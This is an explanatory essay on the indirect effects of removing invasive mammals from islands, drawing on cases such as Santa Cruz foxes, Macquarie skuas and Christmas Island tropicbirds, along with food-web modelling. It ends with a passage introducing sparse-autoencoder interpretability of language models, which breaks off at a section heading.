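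Rabbits may matter most where native prey is seasonal. Many seabirds leave their islands for part of the year, and Russell notes that a colony can keep growing if its predators starve while the birds are away. Rabbits or rodents present all year can keep those predators alive.

After modelling cats, rats and birds, Franck Courchamp and his co-authors published a model of rabbits, cats and birds in 2000. In their simulations, a native species could withstand hyperpredation only if it had some behavioural defence against cats and either bred very fast or had a very high carrying capacity. Few island birds meet those conditions. The rabbits' skill at avoiding cats contributed more to hyperpredation than their fast breeding.

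Rabbits can also protect birds, because a cat that is eating rabbits has less need of birds. The yearly toll is the number of cats multiplied by the number of birds each cat kills, and rabbits raise the first number while lowering the second. Bate and Hilker, in *Rabbits protecting birds*, found that hyperpredation does not always occur and varies in strength when it does. They call the opposite outcome hypopredation. A hypothetical island shows how either can happen:

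| Situation | Cats | Birds killed by each cat in a year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rabbits | 10 | 60 | 600 |
| Rabbits present, cats free to increase | 50 | 20 | 1,000 |
| Rabbits present, cats limited by territory | 20 | 20 | 400 |
| Rabbits just removed, cats still at 50 | 50 | 60 | 3,000 (as a yearly rate) |

Rabbits reduce the number of birds killed if cats defend territories and cannot exceed 20, but increase it if the cats can reach 50. In the second case, removing the rabbits triples the rate at which cats kill birds until the cats starve, and a small bird population might die out before then.

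Ringler and colleagues looked for hyperpredation on Juan de Nova, a 561-hectare island in the Mozambique Channel where cats and black rats live alongside about 450,000 pairs of sooty terns. They identified the prey in 323 cat droppings. Overall, rats made up 46% of the prey animals and mice 19%. While the terns were breeding, they made up 45% and rats 22%. The researchers estimated that one cat eats about 150 terns in a breeding season of 210 days. Only 45% of the terns that cats had killed showed signs of being eaten, so each cat may kill about 330. At that rate, 80 cats, the upper estimate for 2006, would kill about 26,000 terns a year, or 3% of the breeding birds.

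A diet like this fits mesopredator release as well as hyperpredation. The cats' winter diet of rats on Little Barrier Island could mean that cats were suppressing the rats or that rats were keeping the cats alive. In hyperpredation, food limits the rats, so removing the cats barely changes rat numbers and the birds benefit, whereas in mesopredator release, cats limit the rats, so the rats increase. Counting rats as the cats disappear would therefore distinguish the two.

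Ringler and colleagues thought hyperpredation was probably occurring on Juan de Nova, though the cats' territorial behaviour might weaken it. They considered mesopredator release unlikely. On the nearby island of Europa, which has barn owls but no cats, rats did most of the damage. Only 8% of red-tailed tropicbird nests on the main island produced a fledgling in 2008, compared with 32% on an islet where staff were controlling rats. When control on the islet stopped the next year, nest success there fell to 8.5%.

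### Pigs, golden eagles and island foxes

The best-known case of hyperpredation involves a native predator, the golden eagle, and the island fox, which lives only on the Channel Islands off California. Golden eagles visited the islands only irregularly until the 1990s. Roemer, Donlan and Courchamp (2001), in *Golden eagles, feral pigs, and insular carnivores*, concluded that introduced pigs had given the eagles enough food to settle there. The eagles then killed foxes as well as piglets.

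According to Coonan (2005), adult foxes declined from about 450 in 1994 to 15 in 1999 on San Miguel Island, and from over 1,500 to 14 by 2000 on Santa Rosa. Santa Cruz had more than 1,400 foxes in 1994, and Pacific Standard's *The Primitive Science of Restoration* puts the 1999 population at only 60. The pigs were much less vulnerable to the eagles, which Scientific American's *Exotic Pigs Tangle Santa Cruz Food Web* reported had little effect on pig numbers.

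Pigs alone do not explain the timing, because they had lived on the islands since the 1850s. Coonan suggests that the eagles may have come from an expanding mainland population. They may also have settled more easily because the islands no longer had bald eagles, which defend territories. Organochlorine pesticides had eliminated the bald eagles by 1960. If this is right, the pesticides harmed the foxes indirectly, by removing the bald eagles, and the pigs were necessary but not the whole cause.

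Managers wanted to remove both pigs and golden eagles, but disagreed about which to remove first. Pacific Standard reports that some argued for removing the pigs first because the eagles would then leave without anyone having to pay to catch them. Roemer and two colleagues modelled the choice and warned of "a potentially disastrous effect of removing pigs while eagles remain" (quoted in the Los Angeles Times, 2003). Without piglets, the eagles would have to eat something else, and the few remaining foxes were an obvious target.

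Managers began by capturing eagles, 44 of them between 1999 and 2006. In 2005 and 2006, hunters killed 5,036 pigs on Santa Cruz in about 15 months. One pair of eagles evaded capture and nested there before and after the pigs were gone. Collins, Latta and Roemer (2009), in *Does the Order of Invasive Species Removal Matter?*, identified the prey remains in the pair's nests. After the pigs were gone, foxes rose from 17.5% to 51.5% of the pair's prey by weight, and native birds rose from 3.4% to 48.5%.

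The later nest held the remains of 13 foxes, equal to about 5% of the estimated 264 on the island that year. If the pair needed as much food as before, they were eating about three times as many foxes. If all the eagles had done the same, about two-thirds of them would have had to leave or die for total predation on foxes to fall back to its earlier level.

Collins and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence comes from a single nest, and they considered three other explanations. Fox numbers had almost doubled since 2001, so there were more to catch. The capture of neighbouring eagles might have given the pair access to better hunting grounds, or foxes might have become less wary as eagles grew scarce. The researchers thought all three were less likely than the loss of the pigs. The bird remains in the nest support their view, because more foxes, or less wary ones, would not explain why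 the pair also began eating so many ravens and seabirds.

The foxes recovered, and the three northern subspecies came off the endangered species list in 2016, according to Roemer's interview in *Revisiting Roemer et al. 2002* (Sridhar 2017). Managers had also bred foxes in captivity and reintroduced bald eagles, so the recovery does not measure the benefit of removing golden eagles before pigs.

Collins and colleagues suspected the bald eagles of killing foxes, citing bald eagle feathers beside fox carcasses on Santa Rosa, and noted that historic bald eagle nests contained fox remains. Coonan told Pacific Standard that there was "absolutely no evidence" of this. That seems too strong given the feathers and nests, but bald eagles also scavenge, so neither proves they killed the foxes. Any such killing did not prevent the foxes' recovery.

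Carcasses can help distinguish hyperpredation from mesopredator release because they show which animal killed the prey. Roemer had put radio collars on foxes and found dead ones with talon holes in their skulls. Carcasses can also rule out predation. On Santa Catalina, farther south, canine distemper reduced the fox population by about three-quarters.

### Prey switching: stoats after rat poisoning

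The surviving eagles on Santa Cruz changed their diet when they lost their main prey. Predators can also change their diet when managers poison rats, and this can affect native prey long before the number of predators changes.

Murphy and Bradfield's *Change in Diet of Stoats Following Poisoning of Rats* reports on a poisoning at Mapara, a 1,432-hectare forest reserve in New Zealand with about 50 kokako, a rare native bird. In September 1990 managers dropped 1080 poison bait from the air to kill possums, and it also killed most of the rats. Traps caught 14 rats between mid-October and the end of January, compared with 220 in the same months a year before. They caught 17 stoats in each period, though with more traps in the second.

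The researchers examined the guts of stoats from each trapping season:

| | Before poisoning (1989–90) | After poisoning (1990–91) |
|---|---|---|
| Stoats examined | 20 | 28 |
| Guts containing food | 17 | 18 |
| Of these, with rat remains | 12 (71%) | 3 (17%) |
| Of these, with bird remains | 1 (6%) | 10 (56%) |

Four of the ten birds were almost certainly native pigeons, and at least one was a song thrush, an introduced species. The percentages exclude stoats with empty guts, which were more common after the poisoning. Among all the stoats examined, the share that had eaten a bird still rose from 5% to 36%.

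The study had no unpoisoned forest for comparison, and its samples were small. Trapping also began a month after the poisoning, so the original stoats could have died and others moved in. Murphy and Bradfield pointed out that the effect on birds would be the same, because the new stoats were also eating them.

More importantly, the gut contents show what stoats ate but not how many birds died overall. Rats also raid nests, so a bird could be safer with fewer rats even if each stoat ate more birds. The net effect probably differs between species. Murphy and Bradfield could not tell whether the kokako were better or worse off, but thought that hole-nesting birds such as the kaka might be more vulnerable to stoats than to rats. The shift in diet would have been temporary, because rat numbers had recovered by April.

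A later operation had a different result. *Secondary poisoning of stoats after an aerial 1080 poison operation* reports that all 13 stoats with radio transmitters in the poisoned part of Pureora Forest died within 18 days of a drop in August 1997. Two-thirds of the dead stoats contained rat remains. Researchers did not track or trap another stoat there for three months. When stoats die from eating poisoned rats, birds are safe from prey switching until new stoats arrive. Stoats may have recolonised Mapara before trapping began, since they can travel more than 65 km in a month.

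Hungry predators do not always turn to native prey. Russell cites work on Stewart Island, where cats declined along with the rats instead of switching to forest birds. Elsewhere, predators have switched after unplanned losses of prey. *Predation impact on threatened spur-thighed tortoises by golden eagles* describes how golden eagles in Spain shifted to other mammals, birds and reptiles after two viral diseases reduced rabbit numbers. Conservation work increased eagle numbers in the same decades, so the threatened tortoises faced more eagles at a time when those eagles had fewer rabbits to eat.

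Prey switching is faster than mesopredator release. Each predator's diet shifts within weeks, while the number of predators stays the same or falls. In mesopredator release, the number of smaller predators rises, though each may eat much the same food as before. Trap catches alone would not have revealed the shift in diet at Mapara, where the number of stoats caught barely changed.

### Competitor release: mice after rats

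Rats often keep mice scarce on islands where both live, and Russell reports that mice have increased quickly after rat removals on several occasions. Mice can also be dangerous predators of birds, as they are on Gough Island.

Caut, Casanovas and colleagues (2007), in *Rats dying for mice*, found that mice can increase even when managers control both rats and mice. Control kills some mice but also removes rats that were competing with the survivors. If the reduced competition adds more mice than control kills, the population grows.

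A small hypothetical model shows how this works. Let *R* be the number of rats and *M* the number of mice, and let *u* and *v* be the extra death rates that control adds for rats and mice. To keep the model simple, mice have no effect on rats:

growth per rat = 1 − 0.01*R* − *u*

growth per mouse = 1 − 0.01*M* − 0.008*R* − *v*

Setting both growth rates to zero gives these populations:

| Control | *u* (rats) | *v* (mice) | Rats | Mice |
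|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 100 | 20 |
| Rats only | 0.5 | 0 | 50 | 60 |
| Both, but rats harder | 0.5 | 0.2 | 50 | 40 |
| Both equally | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50 | 10 |
| Both, at twice the effort, rats harder | 1 | 0.4 | 0 | 60 |

Killing 50 rats adds 50 × 0.008 = 0.4 to the mice's growth rate. Mice therefore increase unless control adds more than 0.4 to their death rate. Doubling the effort against both species makes the release larger, because it eliminates the rats but not the mice. Caut and colleagues also concluded that stronger and more selective control produces a larger release.

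Eradicating both rats and mice avoids the problem only if the operation kills every mouse. Mice have the lowest eradication success rate of any group in the records that Spatz and colleagues compiled, so a joint operation could easily leave an island with mice and no rats.

*Unexpected consequences of control* reports a field test with four introduced mammals in New Zealand: stoats, rats, mice and possums. The researchers compared sites before and after control with untreated sites, and repeated this at several places. Controlling stoats, the top predator, produced no measurable change in rats or mice. Rats increased after possums, which eat some of the same food, were removed, and mice increased after rats were removed. In these forests, competition mattered more than predation. Replication and untreated sites make this stronger evidence than a comparison over time on a single island, though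 it concerns stoats rather than cats.

On the Channel Islands, native island foxes compete with native spotted skunks, and Scientific American reported that skunk numbers increased as eagles killed the foxes.

In competitor release, as in mesopredator release, a smaller animal increases after a larger one disappears, but the two need only have used the same food or space. Rats may both compete with mice and prey on them. After the rats are gone, mice should be heavier and breed more if food was their main limit, but mainly live longer if predation was. Another test would be to give mice extra food while rats are still present, which should help them much more if they are short of food.

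### Weed release: plants after goats and pigs

Grazing animals damage native plants, but they can also keep introduced ones short, so removing the animals allows both to grow. Collins and colleagues list the spread of introduced plants among the known side effects of eradication.

On Sarigan, a small island in the Northern Marianas, managers removed roughly 900 goats and 70 pigs in 1998 to save the remaining native forest. Within a few years, tree seedlings had become more numerous, but so had an introduced vine, *Operculina ventricosa*, which few people had noticed while the goats were there. The forest benefited at first, but it was unclear whether the vine would later smother the young trees.

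As with cats and birds, goats protect native plants overall only if the weeds that each goat suppresses would do more damage than the goat does. This condition is hard to meet where goats eat nearly every seedling, and it cannot hold where there are no vigorous weeds. On Macquarie Island, tussock grass and the large native herbs grew back after the rabbits were gone.

After an eradication, a fast-growing weed may cover bare ground and then decline as trees shade it, or it may form a mat in which no seedling survives. A survey two years after the eradication cannot show which outcome will follow.

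Small plots fenced against goats can reveal weed release before an eradication begins. Weeding half of the plots by hand shows how much the weeds suppress native seedlings. If the seedlings thrive only in the weeded half, native plants probably won't recover when the goats are removed unless the weeds are also controlled. In mesopredator release, by contrast, the seedlings or nests would show signs of feeding by an animal.

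### Lost food: skuas without rabbits

Native species can come to depend on an introduced one. Brown skuas, the main land predators on Macquarie Island, had eaten rabbits for over a century by the time managers eradicated the rabbits. The effect of rabbits on skuas is strictly a direct one, because it involves no third species, but managers can overlook it if they consider only the harm that a pest does.

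Travers, Lea and colleagues (2020), in *Bottom-up effect of eradications*, combined ten years of breeding surveys with an isotope analysis of the skuas' diet. Isotopes are slightly different forms of an element, and the carbon isotopes in an animal's tissue can show whether its prey fed on land or at sea, which distinguishes rabbits from penguins. The survey areas had about 7.1 skua nests per square kilometre before the eradication. Both nest density and breeding success fell significantly afterwards, and penguins became the main prey of nearly all the skuas.

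Skuas also died from eating poisoned rabbits. Travers and Shaw (2021), in *How rabbit eradication has impacted the brown skua population on Macquarie Island*, put these deaths in the hundreds. To separate the effect of poisoning from that of lost food, the researchers modelled the decline that lost prey alone would have caused and compared it with the actual decline. According to a summary by the TSR Hub, the Australian research programme that published the work, the comparison showed that poisoning had also contributed.

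Poisoning ended with the baiting, so the surviving skuas could in principle rebuild the population, though slowly. But the loss of rabbits lowers the number of skuas the island can feed, and that limit will remain unless other prey replaces the rabbits. Before rabbits arrived, skuas probably ate many burrowing petrels, which cats later made scarce, so the return of the petrels could restore some of the lost food.

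Recent evidence from another island suggests this may not be simple. The University of Cape Town (2026) reported that brown skuas on an island cleared of an invasive predator were increasingly breeding along the coast. The researchers had expected a shift inland, because some of the petrels that inland skuas eat had increased modestly.

Lost food differs from mesopredator release in that it can harm skuas without anything killing more of them. The remaining birds change their diet and raise fewer chicks, and would do so even on an island with no smaller predator. Deaths from poison can hide this effect at first, so surveys need to continue for years after the baiting.

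### Lost shelter: cordgrass and rails

An introduced plant can provide shelter in the same way. In San Francisco Bay, a cordgrass from the Atlantic coast crossed with the native species, and the hybrid spread over mudflats and marshes. Its tall, dense growth gave nesting cover to the California clapper rail, an endangered marsh bird now classed as a Ridgway's rail. The cover also hid the birds from predators, which indirectly increased rail numbers by making hunting less successful.

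Managers began a large campaign against the hybrid cordgrass in 2005 and removed most of it. The native cordgrass had not yet grown back to replace the lost cover, and rail numbers fell by nearly half between 2005 and 2011. The authorities suspended treatment at some sites out of concern for the bird.

Adam Lampert and colleagues modelled this conflict in 2014. The cheapest course for managers who cared only about the weed was to remove it as fast as possible, and those who cared only about restoring native cordgrass should also plant it as fast as possible. When the model included the rail, the best plan was to remove the hybrid more slowly and spread the spending over more years, so that the slow-growing native grass had time to provide cover.

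Predators may kill more rails after the cordgrass is gone, which could look like mesopredator release, but this can happen without an increase in the number of predators. If rails survive better where managers have left or built other cover nearby, and predators are just as numerous there, the loss of shelter is the cause.

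## Forecasting side effects and choosing the order of removal

The islands described so far are a poor guide to how often eradications backfire, because ecologists are more likely to study and publish a surprising failure than an expected success. Planners need to know how common harm is across all eradications and whether it is likely on their own island.

### How often eradications harm native species

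Jones, Holmes and colleagues (2016), in *Invasive mammal eradication on islands results in substantial conservation gains*, searched the literature and interviewed experts to find out how eradicating introduced mammals had affected native animals. They found that 251 eradications on 181 islands had benefited 236 species and done lasting harm to seven. Four threatened species, including Cook's petrel and the island fox, recovered enough to qualify for a lower category of extinction risk.

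About 600 populations of the 236 species benefited, but people had reintroduced 215 of them to islands where introduced mammals had wiped the species out. It is fairer to compare the harm with the 192 populations that were already on the islands and grew. Eight populations declined and had not recovered 3 to 17 years after the eradication, so about 4% of the recorded changes in resident populations were harmful. Jones and colleagues expected four of the eight to recover fully in time.

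This rate covers only animals, so it excludes damage to vegetation. On Palmyra Atoll in the Pacific, native trees recovered after managers eradicated black rats, but introduced coconut palms also spread because rats were no longer eating their seeds. *An invasive appetite*, a study of mouse diets on another island, puts the cost of controlling the palms at over $2.2 million and argues that starting control before the eradication could have reduced it.

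Some harm to animals also goes unrecorded. Jones and colleagues found only 22 studies, covering 63 species, that documented specific responses to an eradication, and very few gave numbers. According to *Decadal change in seabird‐driven isotopes on islands with differing invasion histories*, monitoring is still rare after managers confirm that the pest is gone, and it usually covers only a few species. If managers mostly monitor the species they set out to help, they are more likely to record a gain than an unexpected loss. But poor monitoring misses gains too. Of 107 highly threatened species that Jones and colleagues expected to have benefited, only 21 had documented gains. The true rate of harm could therefore be higher or lower than 4%.

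Pearson, Clark and Hahn (2021) found that unintended outcomes were much more common. They reviewed studies of interventions that add or remove species, including eradication, biological control and rewilding. The studies reported intended outcomes in 51% of cases, both intended and unintended outcomes in 26%, and only unintended outcomes in 10%.

Part of the difference probably comes from the other interventions, since releasing a new species carries its own risks. The reviews also used different units. Jones and colleagues counted species and populations, while Pearson and colleagues counted cases, and a single unexpected loss among many gains can make a case mixed. If each species independently had a 3% chance of harm, a study of ten species would find at least one harmed 26% of the time (1 − 0.97¹⁰).

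Mesopredator release may be less common than its fame suggests. Castle, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Terrestrial mesopredators did not increase after top-predator removal*, describe a large field experiment in Australia in which smaller predators did not increase. They argue that much of the earlier evidence came from weak study designs, and that previous large experiments failed to stop animals moving between treated and untreated areas. Their result may not apply to small islands with few species.

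Removing only one of several invaders seems to be riskier than the overall rate suggests. Across 19 comparisons involving mammals, Ballari and colleagues found that native species did about a quarter of a standard deviation worse after such a removal, a small but statistically significant difference. Partial removals are also common. Jones and colleagues found 49 islands with highly threatened animals where introduced mammals remained after an eradication. Of the 39 islands with only one or two introduced mammal species left, 35 had rodents.

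### From a food web to a forecast

The effects of a single eradication are hard to forecast because a fully quantified model needs a number for every link in the food web. In *Recent advances of quantitative modeling to support invasive species eradication on islands*, Baker and Bode (2021) report that planners comparing just three islands once had to estimate 204 values for how abundant native species would be with different sets of invaders. Baker and Bode think it is probably impossible to measure the links in a whole ecosystem accurately enough to tell helpful removals from harmful ones.

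Qualitative modelling avoids these measurements by starting from the signs of the links alone. Ecologists can analyse webs of up to about four species directly, and use computers for larger ones. The computer version works as follows:

1. Draw the food web, with a plus or minus sign on each link.
2. Give each link a random strength, keeping its sign, and repeat this many times to produce many versions of the web.
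3. Discard unstable versions, in which a small disturbance grows instead of dying away, since the real community has lasted.
4. Discard versions that contradict known responses, such as a rise in mice after an earlier poisoning of rats.
5. Push the target species down in each remaining version, and count how often every other species rises or falls.

The last step adds up the effects along all the paths between two species, as Higashi and Nakajima's formula does.

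The signs alone cannot settle whether birds gain when cats disappear, as the first worked example showed. The same web of cats, rats and birds shows how far the count depends on the strengths that the computer draws. Let *a* be the strength of the cats' direct effect on birds, *b* that of cats on rats, and *c* that of rats on birds. All three effects are harmful. Removing cats changes the number of birds in proportion to

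*a* − *bc*

so birds gain if *a* is greater than *bc* and lose if it is smaller.

Suppose the computer draws each strength at random between 0 and 1. For any given *b* and *c*, the chance that *a* falls below *bc* is *bc*, which averages ½ × ½ = ¼. Birds therefore lose in 25% of the versions and gain in 75%. If the strengths instead range from 0 to 2, birds lose in about 45%, because doubling every strength doubles the direct effect but quadruples the effect through rats. The results differ only because the modeller chose a different range for the same island.

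Discarding versions does not help in a web this small. Every version is stable as long as effects run only from predator to prey, and rats increase in every version when cats are removed. An increase in rats after a trial removal would therefore not rule out any of them. The size of the increase would be informative, but the method uses only the direction. The birds' response would be more useful, for example in a part of the island where staff have already trapped the cats.

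The forecast is much more certain if managers eliminate both predators. Birds then escape both kinds of predation and increase in every version of the model, regardless of the range used for the interaction strengths.

A gain for birds in 75% of model versions is not the same as a 75% chance that they will gain on a real island. Baker and Bode note that people sometimes treat such percentages as the probabilities that standard risk analysis needs, but that this interpretation is debatable. A result that holds in nearly every version, however the modeller draws the interaction strengths, is safer to rely on than one that holds in only a majority.

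### Macquarie Island: the forecast and the outcome

Raymond, McInnes and colleagues (2011), in *Qualitative modelling of invasive species eradication on subantarctic Macquarie Island*, applied this method to the joint eradication of rabbits, rats and mice. In their simulations, native species generally still suffered when only one or two of the three were removed. When all three were removed, tall tussock vegetation recovered, as did burrow-nesting and surface-nesting seabirds. The project was already under way when the study came out, so the results supported a decision the governments had already made.

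In the modelling, mice survived in nearly half of the scenarios that targeted all three species, according to Pyper's *Subantarctic islands in the spotlight*. Ecologists thought that rats were keeping mice scarce on parts of the island, so removing rats would help any mice that survived the bait. If all three mammals disappeared, two non-native birds, redpolls and starlings, might increase and affect the island's plants and larger invertebrates. Both birds probably flew there from Australia and New Zealand in the early 1900s.

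As the main forecast predicted, the tussock grew back and burrowing petrels have increased. The mice did not survive. ACAP's *Modelling the Macquarie Island Pest Eradication Project* (2011) reported in November 2011 that nobody had seen a rodent since the baiting, and later searches found none. One success cannot refute a forecast of failure in nearly half of scenarios, and Pyper reports that on other islands attempts to eradicate mice had failed more often than attempts to eradicate rats. But the mice's release from rats matters only if some mice survive the bait, which depends more on how well the helicopters cover the ground than on the food web.

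The forecast for redpolls and starlings is harder to check because the surveys that recorded the island's recovery tracked plants and seabirds. Testing it would require counts from before and after 2011 of redpolls, starlings and the invertebrates they eat.

### Christmas Island: a majority of versions or a rule

Counting rises and falls was less useful on Christmas Island, where managers are removing cats but cannot eradicate rats. *Predicting the ecosystem-wide impacts of eradication with limited information* (Buckley, Han and colleagues, 2022) modelled the management of cats and black rats there in two ways. The results from counting were too ambiguous to support any recommendation.

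They then tried Boolean analysis, a newer approach that had not yet been tested on a real case. It identifies which combinations of results are possible, regardless of how often each result occurs, and condenses them into rules. For the small web of cats, rats and birds, the rules would be that rats always increase when only cats disappear, birds may then rise or fall, and birds always increase when both predators disappear.

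For the full Christmas Island food web, the rules suggested that managing cats alone was risky for native species and that managing rats as well would reduce the risk. Because money is limited, Buckley and colleagues advised managers to concentrate rat control in the habitats of the native species that matter most.

Boolean analysis avoids treating counts as probabilities, but it doesn't show how likely a possible harm is. It gives the same weight to a version of the food web in which rats devastate the birds as to one in which rats barely affect them. Field measurements can narrow the possibilities for particular species. For example, rats take far too few tropicbird nests to make that population decline. Cat removal can therefore be clearly good for tropicbirds even if it is risky for the island's wildlife in general.

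### Which species to remove first

When managers can't remove all the target species at once, the best order depends on which species eat which. In *Eradicating down the food chain*, Bode, Baker and Plein (2015) studied islands where an introduced predator eats both a native species and an introduced one. They used control theory, a branch of mathematics for choosing the best sequence of actions over time, to find how managers should divide a limited budget.

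The researchers found that it is best to spend the whole budget on the predator first, then gradually shift it to the introduced prey. An abrupt shift is nearly as good, but splitting the budget from the start is much worse. They used California's Channel Islands as their test case and concluded that the same schedule should suit any island with this food web, even if the species differ.

Managers should remove the predator before the introduced prey because the predator is the greater threat to the native species. If they remove the prey first, hungry predators turn to the native species, as the last golden eagles on Santa Cruz did when the pigs were gone. If they remove the predator first, the introduced prey, which does not eat the native species, may increase and become more expensive to remove.

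The rule does not apply to cats, rats and birds, because rats do eat the native birds. Baker and Bode report that removing a larger and a smaller predator at the same time is generally best. In the modelling behind this advice, removing them in sequence can be cheaper, but the native species may then recover poorly. The cheaper order depends mainly on whether the smaller predator prefers the native species or other food.

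The best order can also differ between native species on the same island. Rabbits mattered to Macquarie's seabirds only as other prey for the cats, so removing cats first fitted the rule. But rabbits were the main threat to the island's plants, and cats helped keep their numbers down. Protecting both seabirds and plants would have required moving money to rabbit control quickly once the cats were gone, but the joint baiting did not succeed until ten years later.

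New Zealand's government aims to eradicate stoats, ship rats and possums nationwide by 2050. *Niche partitioning in a guild of invasive mammalian predators* supports starting with stoats if managers cannot remove all the introduced predators together, because removing larger predators first might release the stoats. But removing stoats could in turn release the introduced animals they eat, and the size of that risk is unknown. Rats and mice did not measurably increase after stoat control in the New Zealand pest control field test described earlier, which is mildly reassuring.

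### What waiting costs

Removing all the pest species at once is often impossible, as it is on Christmas Island today and was on Macquarie in the 1990s. Managers can then either remove the species they can now or wait for methods that allow a joint operation. If they wait, birds remain exposed to both predators. Removing the larger predator first leaves birds exposed to the smaller one, whose effect on them may change once it is alone.

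Suppose a joint eradication of cats and rats will become possible in ten years. The choice now is between removing the cats and waiting. If birds decline by 4% a year with both predators present, and by 2% a year with rats alone, waiting leaves 66 of every 100 birds after ten years, while removing the cats now leaves 82. If the two rates are reversed, waiting is better. Removing the cats now should not be compared with a joint eradication now, because nobody can yet carry one out.

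Raymond and colleagues wrote that delaying action to gather more data is often impractical or inadvisable. Baker and Bode describe a way for managers to check this in a particular case. The value of new information is the chance that it would change the decision, multiplied by how much better the new decision would be.

Suppose managers believe there is a 75% chance that removing cats will add 100 birds and a 25% chance that it will reduce the population by 200. Removal would add 0.75 × 100 − 0.25 × 200 = 25 birds on average, so they would go ahead. A trial that revealed the true outcome would stop them in the bad case, saving an average of 0.25 × 200 = 50 birds. If cats would reduce the population by more than 50 birds during the trial, managers should act without it.

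The option with the best average outcome may be the wrong choice if a bad outcome would mean extinction. Baker and Bode note that managers sometimes prefer the option that best avoids a very bad outcome, even if another does better on average. The case for such caution is stronger for a native bird found on only one island than for a seabird with many other colonies.

### Trigger points on Christmas Island

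A forecast that birds will benefit unless rats increase can still be useful if managers decide beforehand how many rats, or how much damage, would make them intervene. Plein and colleagues used a number of rats as the limit for Christmas Island's tropicbirds. Willacy and colleagues expressed the limit as a share of nests, which also reflects changes in the rats' behaviour.

The cat eradication there is still in progress. Staff intensified the removals in 2017 and soon reduced cat density across the island by about 80%. Cameras at tropicbird nests then recorded slightly more rat activity, but no increase in rat damage.

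Willacy and colleagues simulated the tropicbird population over 100 years, 1,000 times for each level of rat predation. They added the nests lost to rats to those lost to other causes, such as abandonment and goshawks:

| Nests lost to rats | All nests lost | Yearly growth rate | Average population after 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 45% | +0.13 | 5,036 |
| 20% | 55% | +0.09 | 4,837 |
| 30% | 65% | +0.05 | 4,192 |
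| 40% | 75% | −0.01 | 717 |
| 50% | 85% | −0.10 | 0 |
| 60% | 95% | −0.21 | 0 |

The population collapses once about three-quarters of nests fail, whatever the cause. Causes other than rats account for about 35%, so rats can take 40% before the population shrinks. If drought, weeds or a shortage of fish raised the other losses to 50%, the population would shrink once rats took more than about 25%. Willacy and colleagues made the same point and advised managers to revise the threshold as conditions change.

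The most extreme scenario, with 70% of nests lost to rats, brings the total to 105%, which is impossible. In that scenario the population nearly vanishes in 17 years, which is also the maximum lifespan of birds in the model, and therefore roughly how long the adults would last if no chicks survived.

Willacy and colleagues suggested that managers could start rat control when average nest losses to rats stay above 40% for, say, five years, or after a single year at 60%, depending on how much risk they accept. Rats took an average of 3% of nests in 2017 and 2018, so losses would have to rise more than tenfold to reach either trigger. Even then, extinction would take more than 15 years because adult tropicbirds are long-lived, which leaves time to respond.

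One bad year at 40% is a weak reason to react because a single year's sample is small. The researchers followed 48 nests in 2018. If rats were taking 40% of nests across the island, a sample of that size could easily show anything from about 26% to 54%. Five years of similar samples would narrow the range to about 34–46%.

But five years is a long time to wait if losses are well above the trigger. If rats took a steady 50% of nests, the single-year trigger would probably not apply, and the model's population would shrink by almost 40% before the five-year trigger applied. A trigger nearer 30% would leave more room for error, since the population is still growing at that level of loss. Willacy and colleagues also suggested adding a buffer to the threshold if the estimates behind it are uncertain.

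A trigger is useful only if managers can act on it. Rat control on Christmas Island works over small areas and for short periods, so staff could protect the main tropicbird colonies but not the whole island. They would need bait stations, trained people and money ready before the trigger is reached. Macquarie's managers had no such reserve when the rabbit virus ran out.

### What to monitor, and what to control beforehand

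Tropicbirds are convenient to monitor, but a trigger based on them may not protect smaller birds. Tropicbirds lose many eggs and chicks on other islands with more rats, even though adults weigh 600–800 g. Rats could seriously harm a smaller species while tropicbirds continued to breed well. Willacy and colleagues suggest extending their method to several complementary species.

Managers also need to monitor the animals they expect to increase. Counts of rats, for example, give early warning and can help managers tell which forecast is right. Baker and Bode recommend preparing several models with different assumptions about the island, such as one in which predators limit rats and another in which food does, then comparing their predictions with early observations.

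Suppose managers consider the two models equally likely before they remove the cats. If cats limit rats, they expect an 80% chance that rats will double within a year, and if food limits rats, only a 20% chance. If rats do double, the probability that cats were limiting them rises from 50% to

(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 80%

Managers could then prepare to control rats before many nests had failed. They still could not tell from the observation whether birds would be worse off overall, because that also depends on how many birds the cats had been killing.

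Some side effects are better dealt with before the eradication than after waiting for a trigger. *An invasive appetite* predicts that introduced plants that mice eat, including ironwood trees and goosegrass, will spread on Sand Island in Midway Atoll once the mice are gone. Controlling these plants while the mice are still eating them should be cheaper than clearing them after they have spread, as managers on Palmyra now have to do with coconut palms.

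## What a single-feature explanation of a neural network can miss

A two-species model of cats and birds makes wrong predictions on some islands because it leaves out changes in the rat population. Researchers who explain a neural network one part at a time can make the same mistake, because changing one part also changes the parts that depend on it. Their advantage over ecologists is that they can rerun a network on the same input as often as they like, with or without any part.

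### Activity, neurons and features

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers. Each layer consists of simple units called neurons, each of which computes a number from the numbers in earlier layers. A layer's activity is the set of numbers it produces for a given input. A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. Its last step gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and tokens with higher logits are more likely to come next.

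Researchers can record the activity of every neuron in a neural network and silence or stimulate any of them, as Anthropic's *decomposing language models into understandable components* explains. But single neurons are hard to interpret. One neuron in a small language model responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) proposed a reason for this. They think networks generally represent a concept as a direction, which is a pattern of activity across many neurons. Researchers call a direction or unit a feature when they interpret it as representing one concept. If the directions are nearly at right angles to each other, a network can store more concepts than it has neurons, though the concepts interfere with each other somewhat. They called this superposition and showed that it occurs in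 small networks trained on artificial data.

To find features, researchers often train a second, simpler network on recordings of the first one's activity. This second network is a sparse autoencoder. It converts the activity into a long list of feature strengths, most of them zero, and then uses the list to rebuild the activity:

activity ≈ *b* + *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + *f*₃*d*₃ + …

Here *d*₁ is the direction of the first feature, *f*₁ is how strongly that feature is active, and *b* is a constant. Training reduces the error in the rebuilt activity, while a penalty on the feature strengths keeps most of them at zero. The features come without names, so researchers label them, usually by reading the text that activates each one most strongly.

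In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Templeton, Conerly and colleagues applied this method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model Anthropic released that year. Their largest autoencoder had about 34 million features, of which roughly 65% were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens. On average, fewer than 300 were active on any one token. One feature responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to pictures of it. *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?* (2026) describes sparse autoencoders as now a standard tool for studying language models.

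### A list of features as evidence of safety

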